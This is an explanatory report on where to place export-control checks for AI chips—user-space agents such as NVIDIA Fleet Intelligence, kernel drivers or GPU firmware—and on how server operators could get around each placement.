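# Where to run governance checks on AI chips: GPU security firmware, host drivers or user-space agents

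## The layers of a GPU server and who controls each

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which they install by the thousand in data centers. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced of these chips, but once a chip is sold, it is hard to tell where it went or who is using it. Some researchers and legislators therefore want code on or near the chip to check this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one such bill, the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

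A rule might let a chip run only in certain countries, only while its owner holds a license, or only up to a usage quota. The code that checks compliance could be an ordinary program on the server (a user-space agent), part of the operating system's software for managing the GPU (the kernel driver), or software on the small processors inside the GPU (firmware). The server's operator, who may be the party the rule restricts, has complete control over some of these layers and very little over others.

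### Location, license and quota

GPS is a poor basis for a location check because people can fake the signal and the chips would need antennas. Avellar and Grunewald expect an alternative, timing the chip's reply to a server, to be workable within about a year. A landmark server at a known position sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time.

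Signing a message means computing a number, called a digital signature, from the message and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The public key cannot be used to produce new signatures. If the private key never leaves the chip, a reply with a valid signature must have come from that chip.

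Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives this maximum distance as the radius r = ½ρκc, where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signals travel. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and κ is two thirds, roughly the value for glass fiber, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. The inputs are the chip's key, the landmark's position and the round-trip time, and the output is a circle on the map.

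A quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because the host (the server's CPU, memory and operating system) can add delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regulator could assume the worst about slow replies. Estimating distance from typical internet delays gives a smaller circle of possible locations, but it is easier to fool, because an operator who rents private fiber can get replies back faster than is typical and make a chip look closer than it is.

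*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design for a license check. The license is a file that contains the ID of one chip, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the check uses this key, the chip's built-in ID and the highest license number the chip has already used to verify the license. If the license is valid, the chip computes. Otherwise it halts and returns an error message requesting a new license.

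A quota check needs a meter and a limit. Petrie combines the quota with the license, so every clock cycle reduces the allowance and the chip stops when it reaches zero. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, and energy. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use, which are easy to write rules about.

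A quota check can also leave the chip running and produce a signed total for the regulator. The timed location check also produces only evidence, unless someone links it to a license. A report affects the operator only after somebody receives it, believes it and acts on it. A halt takes effect immediately if the operator cannot remove the code that triggers it.

### One job on its way to the compute cores

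When a server trains a model on an H100, a Hopper-generation NVIDIA data-center GPU, the application sends commands and data through the CUDA user-mode driver and across the PCIe bus to the GPU's compute cores. The results return across the same bus. The other layers in the table below make this route possible but do not carry the commands and data for each training step. The kernel driver and the firmware of the GSP, a small processor inside the GPU, set up the GPU and manage its resources. The start-up code of the FSP, another small processor inside the GPU, runs when the GPU powers on.

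| Layer | Who writes the code | Who can replace it | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, and any user-space agent | Operator, customer or a software vendor | Operator | Host's disk |
| CUDA user-mode driver | NVIDIA, closed source | Operator | Host's disk |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA, published source | Operator, including with a version of the operator's own | Host's disk |
| PCIe bus | Nobody: it is a hardware connection | Operator, by hand | None |
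| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Operator, but only with a version that NVIDIA has signed | Host's disk; the driver loads it at start-up |
| FSP start-up code | NVIDIA | Nobody | Read-only memory inside the GPU |
| Compute cores | NVIDIA designs the circuits; the application supplies the instructions | Nobody can replace the circuits | The silicon itself |

The application is the training program. It calls on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and the CUDA user-mode driver turns those calls into commands that the GPU can execute. This driver is a library file, and NVIDIA keeps its source code closed, though that gives less protection than it might seem to. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues loaded modified libraries alongside the closed components to observe what those components did. An administrator of any server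 can do the same. A user-space agent also runs at this level, and the operator can start, stop or replace it like any other program.

The kernel driver sets up the GPU, allocates its memory and opens the channels that carry commands to it. Once a channel is open, the user-mode driver can submit work through it directly. With every release, NVIDIA publishes the source code for the kernel modules that make up this driver, under licenses that permit changes, and explains how to build them. It also offers a proprietary version for some older GPUs, but Blackwell (the generation after Hopper) and later GPUs work only with the open modules. Operators of the newest chips can therefore always read and modify the source code for this layer.

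Commands and data then cross PCIe, the standard bus between a CPU and its expansion cards. Gu and colleagues treat the bus as untrusted because someone who controls the host can read or alter its traffic. In ordinary mode, an administrator can also use the bus to access the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings and status. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which shields a tenant's data and code from the host, blocks most of this access. To measure how much, Gu and colleagues read one 16-megabyte window of registers four bytes at a time. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned something other than zero or an error in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential-computing mode.

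On the far side of the bus are the GPU's microcontrollers, and three of them matter for governance checks.

- **FSP**, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from unchangeable memory inside the GPU as soon as the power comes on, before the host has loaded its driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes its main task on Hopper and Blackwell: to verify the first piece of firmware that the driver hands over and start it only if the signature is valid.
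- **GSP**, the GPU System Processor, runs NVIDIA's resource-management firmware, which initializes the GPU and manages its resources. The driver on the host's CPU used to do much of this work and now sends requests to GSP.
- **SEC2**, the Secure Processor, decrypts and verifies data that a tenant sends to the GPU in confidential-computing mode. Gu and colleagues conclude, largely from NVIDIA's patents, that it also produces the GPU's signed reports about itself, although a talk at an NVIDIA conference gave that job to FSP.

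The FSP's signature check is an example of secure boot, in which a processor runs a piece of code only after verifying the manufacturer's signature on it. Code that nobody can rewrite verifies the first piece, and each verified piece then verifies the next.

Secure boot explains why the table lists firmware that the operator cannot alter, even though it is stored on the operator's own disk. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP files come with the driver and go into an ordinary directory on the host. The operator can delete, copy or edit them, but an edited file no longer matches its signature, so the GPU will not run it. An older release still has a valid signature, so chips also need rollback protection, a hardware record of the oldest firmware version they will accept.

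NVIDIA's page also describes a driver setting that turns off GSP firmware. On GPUs that still work with the firmware off, anyone who can change this setting could easily skip a check inside the firmware, even though they couldn't edit it.

The last layer consists of the compute cores, which do the arithmetic, and the GPU memory beside them. The cores execute whatever instructions arrive from the application. The arithmetic doesn't depend on where the chip is or whether anyone has licensed it, so any restriction has to come from a layer above.

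Secure boot happens inside the machine, where outsiders can't see it, but attestation lets them check the result. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a key held inside it, and the recipient compares them with values the manufacturer has published. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found 64 such measurements in each report, each containing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the measured code changes. The key traces back to a secret that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. A regulator can therefore use attestation to learn which chip produced a report and what firmware it runs. Attestation doesn't reveal the chip's location by itself, and the report still has to pass through the operator's host and network to reach the regulator.

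### The operator

To compare placements, we treat the operator as an attacker who has administrator rights on the host, can install any operating system or driver, controls the network between the server and the outside world, and physically possesses the machine. Anyone who has bought a server ordinarily has this much control.

Confidential computing assumes a similar attacker. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe includes someone who controls the host's boot firmware and operating system, rewrites the firmware on the GPU's board, or pulls the GPU out of its slot. But confidential computing protects the tenant, and it trusts the tenant's virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the host) with full rights to configure the GPU. An operator who wants to get round an export rule can also act as the tenant, and is then trusted. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security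 has mostly protected users from other people, whereas governance has to treat the user as a possible attacker. A security result for confidential-computing mode therefore applies to governance only if it still holds when the tenant is hostile.

Operators also differ in how hard they will try to get around a governance mechanism. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings. It uses "adversary" for anyone who makes such an attempt, which may just be a company evading a regulation.

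In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. This setting includes careless operators, firms that let a license lapse or move servers without telling anyone but would comply if complying were easy.

In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but want to stay hidden. Commercially motivated operators fit this description because they make money from restricted chips and need to stay in business. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly replaced machines that had already gone to China with non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so that inspectors would find the servers they expected. Such a scheme costs a lot of money and fails if anyone discovers it.

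Attackers in an openly adversarial setting will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. State-backed operators roughly fit this category, but a government that has signed an agreement on AI may have good reason to cheat secretly, and a company in a country that will never prosecute it may not bother to hide.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers by their resources instead. Commercial actors mostly exploit flaws in code and configuration. Well-funded groups outside government can also use electrical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage at the right moment. States have laboratories where they can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture,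 which would affect a whole production run.

An operator can copy a modified driver to ten thousand servers at almost no cost. Petrie therefore gives priority to stopping attacks that an operator could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, even if a skilled laboratory could still defeat the check on one. The value of physical protection also depends on how adversarial the operator is. CNAS suggests that chips showing lasting evidence of tampering could be secure enough where inspectors can examine them periodically. That may hold for an operator who fears exposure, but an openly adversarial one can refuse the inspection, or allow it and keep tampering.

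## What it means to bypass a check

Bypassing a check means getting useful work out of the GPU without satisfying the check. An operator can break a rule without bypassing a check. For example, if an operator gets a license by lying to the regulator on the application, the check still works correctly when it finds a valid license and lets the chip run.

If a program or driver on the host checks for a valid license before the GPU starts work, an operator who controls the host can defeat that check in seven ways.

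| How the check fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Never installed | The operator sets up a new server and leaves the license program out. |
| Removed | The operator uninstalls the program once the inspectors have gone. |
| Altered | The operator edits the program so that it accepts every license. |
| Replaced | The operator switches to another driver that runs the GPU just as well and contains no check. |
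| Fed false inputs | The operator sets the server's clock back, so an expired license looks current. |
| Cut off from its server | The operator blocks the network connection, so news that the regulator has revoked the license never arrives. |
| Swapped for an older version | The operator reinstalls the last release from before the manufacturer added the check. |

An operator can bypass a check without altering its code by changing the clock or blocking the network, so protecting the code isn't enough. The check also needs inputs that the operator cannot forge and a rule for what happens when no answer arrives from the server. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, lists a false time among the threats to a confidential virtual machine, even though the host cannot read or change that machine's private memory.

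Signatures alone don't prevent someone from installing an older release, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats rollback protection as critical to any firmware-based rule that will change over time.

### Binding checks and evidence

A check is binding if the GPU does no useful work both when the check is absent and when it returns a negative result. Otherwise, the check can at most produce evidence.

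Suppose a driver refuses to start the GPU without a valid license. The check is not binding if the operator can install a driver that lacks it and the same GPU then runs. Someone who tests only with an expired license will see the GPU sit idle and may wrongly conclude that the check is binding.

Measured boot and trusted boot differ in the same way. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* explains that measured boot only records what software the machine loads. A machine with altered software still starts normally, but anyone who checks the record can see the change. Trusted boot also compares each measurement with the expected value and halts if they differ.

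A designer also has to decide what happens when the connection to the regulator fails. If the chip works until the regulator sends a message to stop it, an operator can keep it working by cutting the network. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes a dead man's switch, which lets the chip work only if it has recently received approval. However, an honest operator's chips also stop if the connection stays down for too long. Petrie suggests making each approval last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

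"Useful work" is a matter of degree. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organization, to cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. An operator would need a hundred such GPUs to match one licensed GPU, so large training runs would be prohibitively expensive, but small jobs might still be possible. Ansari compares the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts processor features in a similar way.

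Evidence can still have a strong effect if whoever receives it controls something the operator needs. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In one example, a manufacturer stores an encrypted AI model on its customers' devices and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation, so a device that fails cannot run the model. An export regulator has no such key to withhold, because an ordinary GPU needs nothing from the regulator to do arithmetic.

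In another example, the relying party is a protected hardware timer inside the machine, which forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the system's health. A similar timer on an AI chip could enforce a check that would otherwise only give a regulator evidence.

CNAS makes the same distinction between "verification", in which a user proves a claim about how the chip is used, and "operating licenses", which can disable the chip. It suggests using the license when, for example, a user refuses to take part in legally required verification. A regulator can therefore rely on evidence for routine oversight and apply a binding check to operators who stop providing it.

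### Why checks on the host bind only the willing

The case against relying on the host has four steps:

1. The operator decides what the host's CPU runs.
2. The operator can therefore remove or change any check that runs there.
3. The GPU computes without the check.
4. Checks on the host therefore bind only the operators who consent to them.

Measured boot qualifies the first step a little, because the operator can still run any software but can't hide the choice from someone who verifies the measurements. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), a critique from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that owners can still alter their software but that other computers may then refuse to interact with theirs. It also describes sealed storage, which locks data with a key derived from the identity of both the program and the machine, so an altered program can't recover the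 data it locked. A check could guard a valuable secret this way, so that an operator who changed the check would lose the secret, but the GPU's arithmetic doesn't depend on any such secret.

In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware stops the host from reading or changing the machine's private memory, and attestation lets an outsider confirm what software the machine started with. If a regulator supplied such a machine with a license check inside, the operator could not edit the check while it ran, but could still decline to start the machine. As Reshetova and Bilbao explain, the host creates, pauses and destroys these machines, and can deny them processor time, memory or network access at any time.

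Nothing ties the GPU to the regulator's virtual machine, either. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe includes an attacker who detaches a GPU and assigns it to a different virtual machine. The operator may be unable to choose what runs inside the regulator's virtual machine but can choose whether to run it at all, which is enough for the second step.

The second step also covers replacing a program or passing one off as another. Schoen recalls that MSN, Microsoft's online service, once briefly blocked rival browsers. Their users got in by making the browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's. MSN had relied on a report from software that its users controlled, and no hardware backed up that report. A regulator who accepts an unsigned report from a program on the operator's server has the same problem.

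The third step depends on how the manufacturer designs the chip. Petrie shows how a chip could make it false. The 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block controls some operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the host passes it to whoever authorizes use of the chip.
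3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block verifies the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

The host only carries messages here. An operator who deletes or replaces the host's software still cannot produce a signed license, so the chip stays idle. An old license won't work again because the block picks a new 128-bit random number each time. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100.

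Ansari lists such off-switches as still needing research and development, because nobody has built them into an AI chip. Signed firmware could enforce a similar rule on existing chips, but it would protect less well against physical attack. If the only check is a program on the host, however, the third step holds.

An operator may keep an unwelcome check running if the consequences of removing it are bad enough. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. NVIDIA also visits customers' sites to confirm that delivered products are still where they should be. A neocloud that needs NVIDIA's next generation of chips has a good reason to leave the tool running. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests similar pressure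 to make owners install new firmware. Owners who refuse could lose their warranty or their favorable status for future purchases, or the law could compel them.

An operator who cares only about money will keep the check if pL > G, where p is the probability that someone notices the check is missing and acts, L is what the operator would then lose, and G is the gain from running without the check. Site visits and signed reports raise p, and dependence on a single supplier raises L. L is much smaller for someone who holds smuggled chips, has no contract with the manufacturer and lives beyond the reach of the courts.

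*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on chips that enforce rules themselves, argues that penalties after the fact may be inadequate if one violation could cause a catastrophe. It therefore sets a much higher standard, under which nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. In its proposed design, a separate compliance processor must approve instructions before they can reach the main processor.

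How much this objection matters depends on the rule. If a thousand chips end up in the wrong country, a fine and a supply ban may deter the next smuggler. They would do little about a dangerous model already trained on those chips.

### One license check in three places

Suppose an operator has no license, and the manufacturer tries the same license check in each placement in turn. The check examines the license file and returns yes or no.

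If the check is a user-space agent, the operator can leave it off. Applications send their work to the GPU without going through the agent, so training goes ahead as before. This takes administrator rights but no programming skill. If the regulator expects a daily report, missing reports will attract attention, so the operator also has to fake them, which is easy if the chip doesn't sign them.

A check in the kernel driver is in the same file as code that the GPU needs, so the operator can't just delete the driver. The operator has to replace it with one that sets up the GPU without checking for a license. The replacement could be an older release, or a version built from NVIDIA's published source code with the check removed. Building the modified version requires a competent programmer, but it only has to be done once because the operator can then copy it to every server.

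The operator can't edit a check in signed firmware. Bypassing it requires something less convenient: an older signed release that the chip still accepts, a mode in which the GPU works without the firmware, a flaw in the current release, or a physical attack on the chip. Petrie warns that a physical attack could succeed by defeating a single point of failure. The thousands of separate security blocks are meant to prevent this, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control.

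Moving the check into firmware makes it harder to alter but doesn't ensure that a failed check stops the GPU. If the firmware only writes "no license" in a log, the GPU keeps training. In Petrie's 2024 design, by contrast, the chip can't complete any computation until it has a valid license. Petrie also recommends attaching the usage checks to operations that the chip must perform often and that are hard to disable. Otherwise an operator might find a way to use the chip without triggering them.

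False inputs can defeat a check even when it runs in firmware. If a license expired on a certain date and the firmware got the date from the host, the operator could keep using the license by supplying an earlier date, without modifying the signed code. A license that instead allowed a set number of clock cycles would avoid this trick because the chip counts the cycles itself, though someone with physical access might tamper with the counter.

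### The reversal of trust

Firmware signatures, attestation and confidential computing look reusable for governance checks, though confidential computing exists to protect a tenant from the host. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) states that trusted hardware in general aims to keep its guarantees even if someone has compromised its owner, such as a cloud provider. Distrust of the owner is therefore not new, but governance differs in whom it protects and in what the people at the site want.

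A tenant with confidential data wants the protection to work. The tenant examines the attestation report and can withhold the data if something is wrong, so the cloud provider has a commercial reason to keep the protection working. An export rule, however, protects an outside party, perhaps a foreign government. The owner and the tenant may be the same company, and nobody at the site benefits from a working check.

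Schoen objected to this reversal in 2003, when the computer industry was planning to add attestation to personal computers. The plans did not distinguish between software that protects owners from attackers and software that protects a computer from its owner. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting only the owner make the machine issue an inaccurate attestation. Owners would still be able to detect whether an intruder had changed their software, but other people could no longer use attestation to dictate what software owners ran. The companies behind the plans resisted the idea.

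An owner override would make attestation useless for governance, since an operator could report approved firmware while running something else. Regulators need the property that Schoen wanted to remove, which is that owners can't falsify attestation. Schoen's objection still applies to AI chips, because a mechanism that can enforce an export rule against an owner could also enforce rules that the owner has better reasons to reject.

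The reversal also weakens some assumptions about physical security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that users of confidential computing must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware against physical attack. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) similarly finds that current systems assume people with physical access will not attack them. This assumption is reasonable when the hardware is held by a cloud provider with a reputation to protect, but in governance the person with physical access may be the attacker. CNAS warns that manufacturers don't typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

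Confidential computing also does not guarantee availability. Gu and colleagues put denial of service outside the threat model, because anyone who controls the host can cause it at will. Intel's security specification for its confidential virtual machines excludes it for the same reason. Tenants can accept this gap because they will notice if the host refuses to run a job, and can take the work to another provider without having revealed any data.

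An operator can completely bypass a check that isn't binding by giving it no processor time or network connection and using the GPU for something else. This breaks none of the protections that the manufacturer promised. If the GPU can't run without the check's approval, an operator who refuses to run the check only leaves its own chips idle. However, a binding check also makes the operator depend on the regulator staying available. Petrie notes that the chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every key that could sign licenses, and recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

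## Checks in software the operator installs

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence is the main working example of a user-space agent that can serve as a governance check. It collects data about a customer's GPUs and displays it on a web dashboard. NVIDIA first offered it to find failing or idle hardware, and now also wants some customers to use it to help prevent smuggling. The agent can't stop a GPU from working, so it can only produce evidence.

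### How Fleet Intelligence works

An operator first applies for access. NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes a survey and an application form, which NVIDIA reviews before it admits the customer. According to NVIDIA's launch post and the agent's manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*, setting up a server then works like this:

1. The operator installs the agent with a Linux package manager, like most other server software. On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the operator can use an installer called Helm instead.
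2. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and the monitoring tools it needs.
3. The operator enrolls the server by giving the agent a key from the customer's account. The agent exchanges the key for a token, which it stores on the host and uses whenever it sends data.
4. Two monitoring tools, GPUd and NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), read the state of the GPUs and the rest of the server, including power, temperature and errors.
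5. The agent streams the readings to NVIDIA's cloud service.
6. The server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. The operator can then look up its errors, compare it with other machines and produce reports.

The agent also collects attestation reports from Blackwell GPUs and the generation after them, Vera Rubin, but not from Hopper GPUs such as the H100. NVIDIA's service verifies the reports daily.

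The agent is read-only, so it reports on the server without changing its settings. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it also said that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that if NVIDIA learned through the service that someone had smuggled a GPU to China, it couldn't switch the GPU off, though it could probably use the data to work out how the GPU got there.

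The dashboard groups servers into compute zones, which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as sets of machines in similar locations, such as one data center, state or country. A guide to a later version, NVIDIA's *Inventory*, tells operators to give the agent the zone's name when they enroll a server. The operator therefore chooses the zone label, which by itself is not evidence of the server's location.

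NVIDIA has said the service can also verify location, but didn't explain how in its November 2026 announcement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, though perhaps not near a border. Timing can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

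### From an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cited a Reuters report that NVIDIA had developed a feature that indicates which country a chip is in, but operators had to sign up for it. NVIDIA gave early access to customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. In May 2026, it made the service available free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-center GPUs.

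Pressure to use Fleet Intelligence grew in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, then issued new rules. Under these rules, companies need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

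The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on November 30. NVIDIA described the tool as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits. The announcement was part of a wider compliance program. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

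NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no total for comparison, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its GPUs this is. The share must be fairly small, because NVIDIA's own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The new requirement also leaves out neoclouds in the United States and organizations that buy GPUs for their own use.

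### The case for an agent

An agent is much quicker to introduce than new hardware because the operator can install it on servers that are already running, including some with fairly old chips. Version 1.4 of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* added support for the A100, a GPU two generations older than Blackwell, according to its release notes. A regulator who wants to cover chips that companies bought years ago needs checks that can be added to existing hardware.

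Customers can also find out what the agent does. NVIDIA publishes the source code of *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) under the Apache-2.0 license, which lets anyone read, change and share it. An operator can have the agent write its readings to a local file and inspect them. A foreign company that suspects an American supplier of spying can therefore check what the agent collects, though not what NVIDIA does with the data afterwards.

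The agent gives NVIDIA no new power over the chip. If the service fails or wrongly marks a server as suspicious, the customer's GPUs keep running, whereas a dead man's switch could halt them. The agent also provides information that a check inside the GPU might lack, such as the host's operating system and network activity.

Honest operators have their own reasons to run the agent. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the service for catching active failures and early warning signs, and NVIDIA says the agent should use less than 1% of processor time. But operators can get much of this benefit without reporting anything to NVIDIA, because DCGM works as a local monitoring tool and the agent has an offline mode that saves the data to files. The monitoring may persuade a company to install the agent, but a company that wants to hide some of its GPUs can monitor those privately.

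### What the operator still controls

NVIDIA designed the agent for customers who want it, so it is easy to turn off. The manual lists commands for stopping the agent and for unenrolling a server, after which the server sends no more data. Customers need these commands to retire machines or fix login problems.

Stopping an enrolled agent leaves a trace. The dashboard shows when each server last made contact, and version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the last 10 days. Customers can have the service automatically remove servers that stay offline for a chosen period, but it records these removals, and the servers still appear in inventory reports. These records don't show why a server stopped making contact, so one awaiting repair looks the same as one being shipped to another country.

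An operator with some programming skill can also modify the agent, because its source code is public. The token shows that the sender has access to the customer's account but not that the sender is running NVIDIA's original program, so a modified agent could send invented readings. Attestation makes it much harder to report a Blackwell GPU that doesn't exist, but it doesn't protect the other readings. For an H100, the service relies entirely on software that the operator controls.

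Even an unmodified agent may report fewer GPUs than the server contains. In early versions, if NVIDIA's management software couldn't detect one GPU, the agent failed to send any of its initial information about the server. NVIDIA treated this as a bug, and since version 1.4 the agent has reported whichever GPUs it can detect. This suits a customer with a broken GPU, but an auditor would want to be alerted to the missing one.

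### Enrolling 9,000 chips out of 10,000

The simplest way for an operator to mislead an auditor is to leave the agent off some servers, which requires no false data. Suppose an operator buys 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in 1,250 servers of eight and installs the agent on 1,125 of the servers. The dashboard accurately shows 9,000 GPUs as healthy, online and passing attestation. The other 1,000 don't appear, even as offline or faulty, because the service has never received data from them.

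Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. A signed report wouldn't reveal the gap here, because NVIDIA would be signing an accurate list of 9,000 GPUs.

Only someone who also has the sales record, which lists the serial number of every GPU the operator bought, can tell which GPUs are missing. The GPUs that need an explanation are those in the sales record that do not report to the service, in this case 1,000 GPUs. Someone who has only the list of reporting GPUs cannot tell this operator from one who bought 9,000 GPUs and enrolled them all.

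S may be hard to compile. NVIDIA sells many GPUs through server makers, which may sell to resellers, so the name of the final buyer can depend on the records of other companies, and those companies may not be reliable. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that one of the three men charged in the Super Micro case co-founded the company. If the people who keep the sales records are also diverting chips, they can record a false buyer, and those GPUs will never appear in this operator's S. Errors can also be accidental, as when NVIDIA had to fix a bug that gave some GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers in the inventory.

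A gap doesn't prove that the operator has broken a rule, since some GPUs may be spares, broken or still in their boxes. Somebody has to visit and look, but the agent can make the visit much more efficient. Suppose the operator has shipped 500 of the 1,000 unenrolled GPUs abroad, and inspectors ask to see GPUs that they choose at random. If a fraction m of the GPUs on their list is missing, the probability that n choices include at least one missing GPU is approximately

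1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If inspectors have only the sales record, m is 5%, and they need to check 90 GPUs for a 99% chance of catching the operator. If they choose from the 1,000 GPUs that don't report, m is 50%, and they need to check only seven. This assumes that the reports from the other 9,000 are true. If inspectors chose from the dashboard's list instead, they would find every GPU in place, however many they checked.

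The operator might also keep all 10,000 GPUs in the same building and rent the unenrolled ones to a customer whom the rules exclude. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centers have needed a US license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). A site visit that only counted GPUs would miss a violation of this rule because all of them would be there.

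### What the contract has to enforce

Fleet Intelligence doesn't enforce any of the following conditions by itself:

| Condition | What the software contributes | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs the agent | Nothing | NVIDIA's terms of sale and partner program |
| The operator enrolls every GPU | A list of enrolled GPUs | Comparison with sales records, then site visits |
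| The agent keeps running | The time of each server's last contact | Someone who investigates silent servers |
| The GPUs stay where they are allowed to be | Evidence of location | BIS audits and site visits |
| A smuggled GPU stops working | Nothing | A binding check, which the agent doesn't provide |

NVIDIA hasn't made public how it will enforce the requirement. On the day of the announcement, Voltgrid News noted that the company hadn't said when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers or what happens to operators who decline. The announcement also doesn't specify a penalty for a customer who enrolls and later stops reporting.

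NVIDIA's strongest leverage probably comes from its control over supply. Besides the reported link to Cloud Partner status, Faisal cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must now give NVIDIA their customer lists before it allocates them GPUs. NVIDIA can also reportedly take GPUs back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. A contract could let NVIDIA do the same when reports are missing, but NVIDIA hasn't said that its contracts do.

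A supplier can also cut off a whole region. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that the company had halted shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It did so because of the new license requirement, not because operators had failed to use Fleet Intelligence, but those who depend on NVIDIA will have noticed how quickly deliveries can stop.

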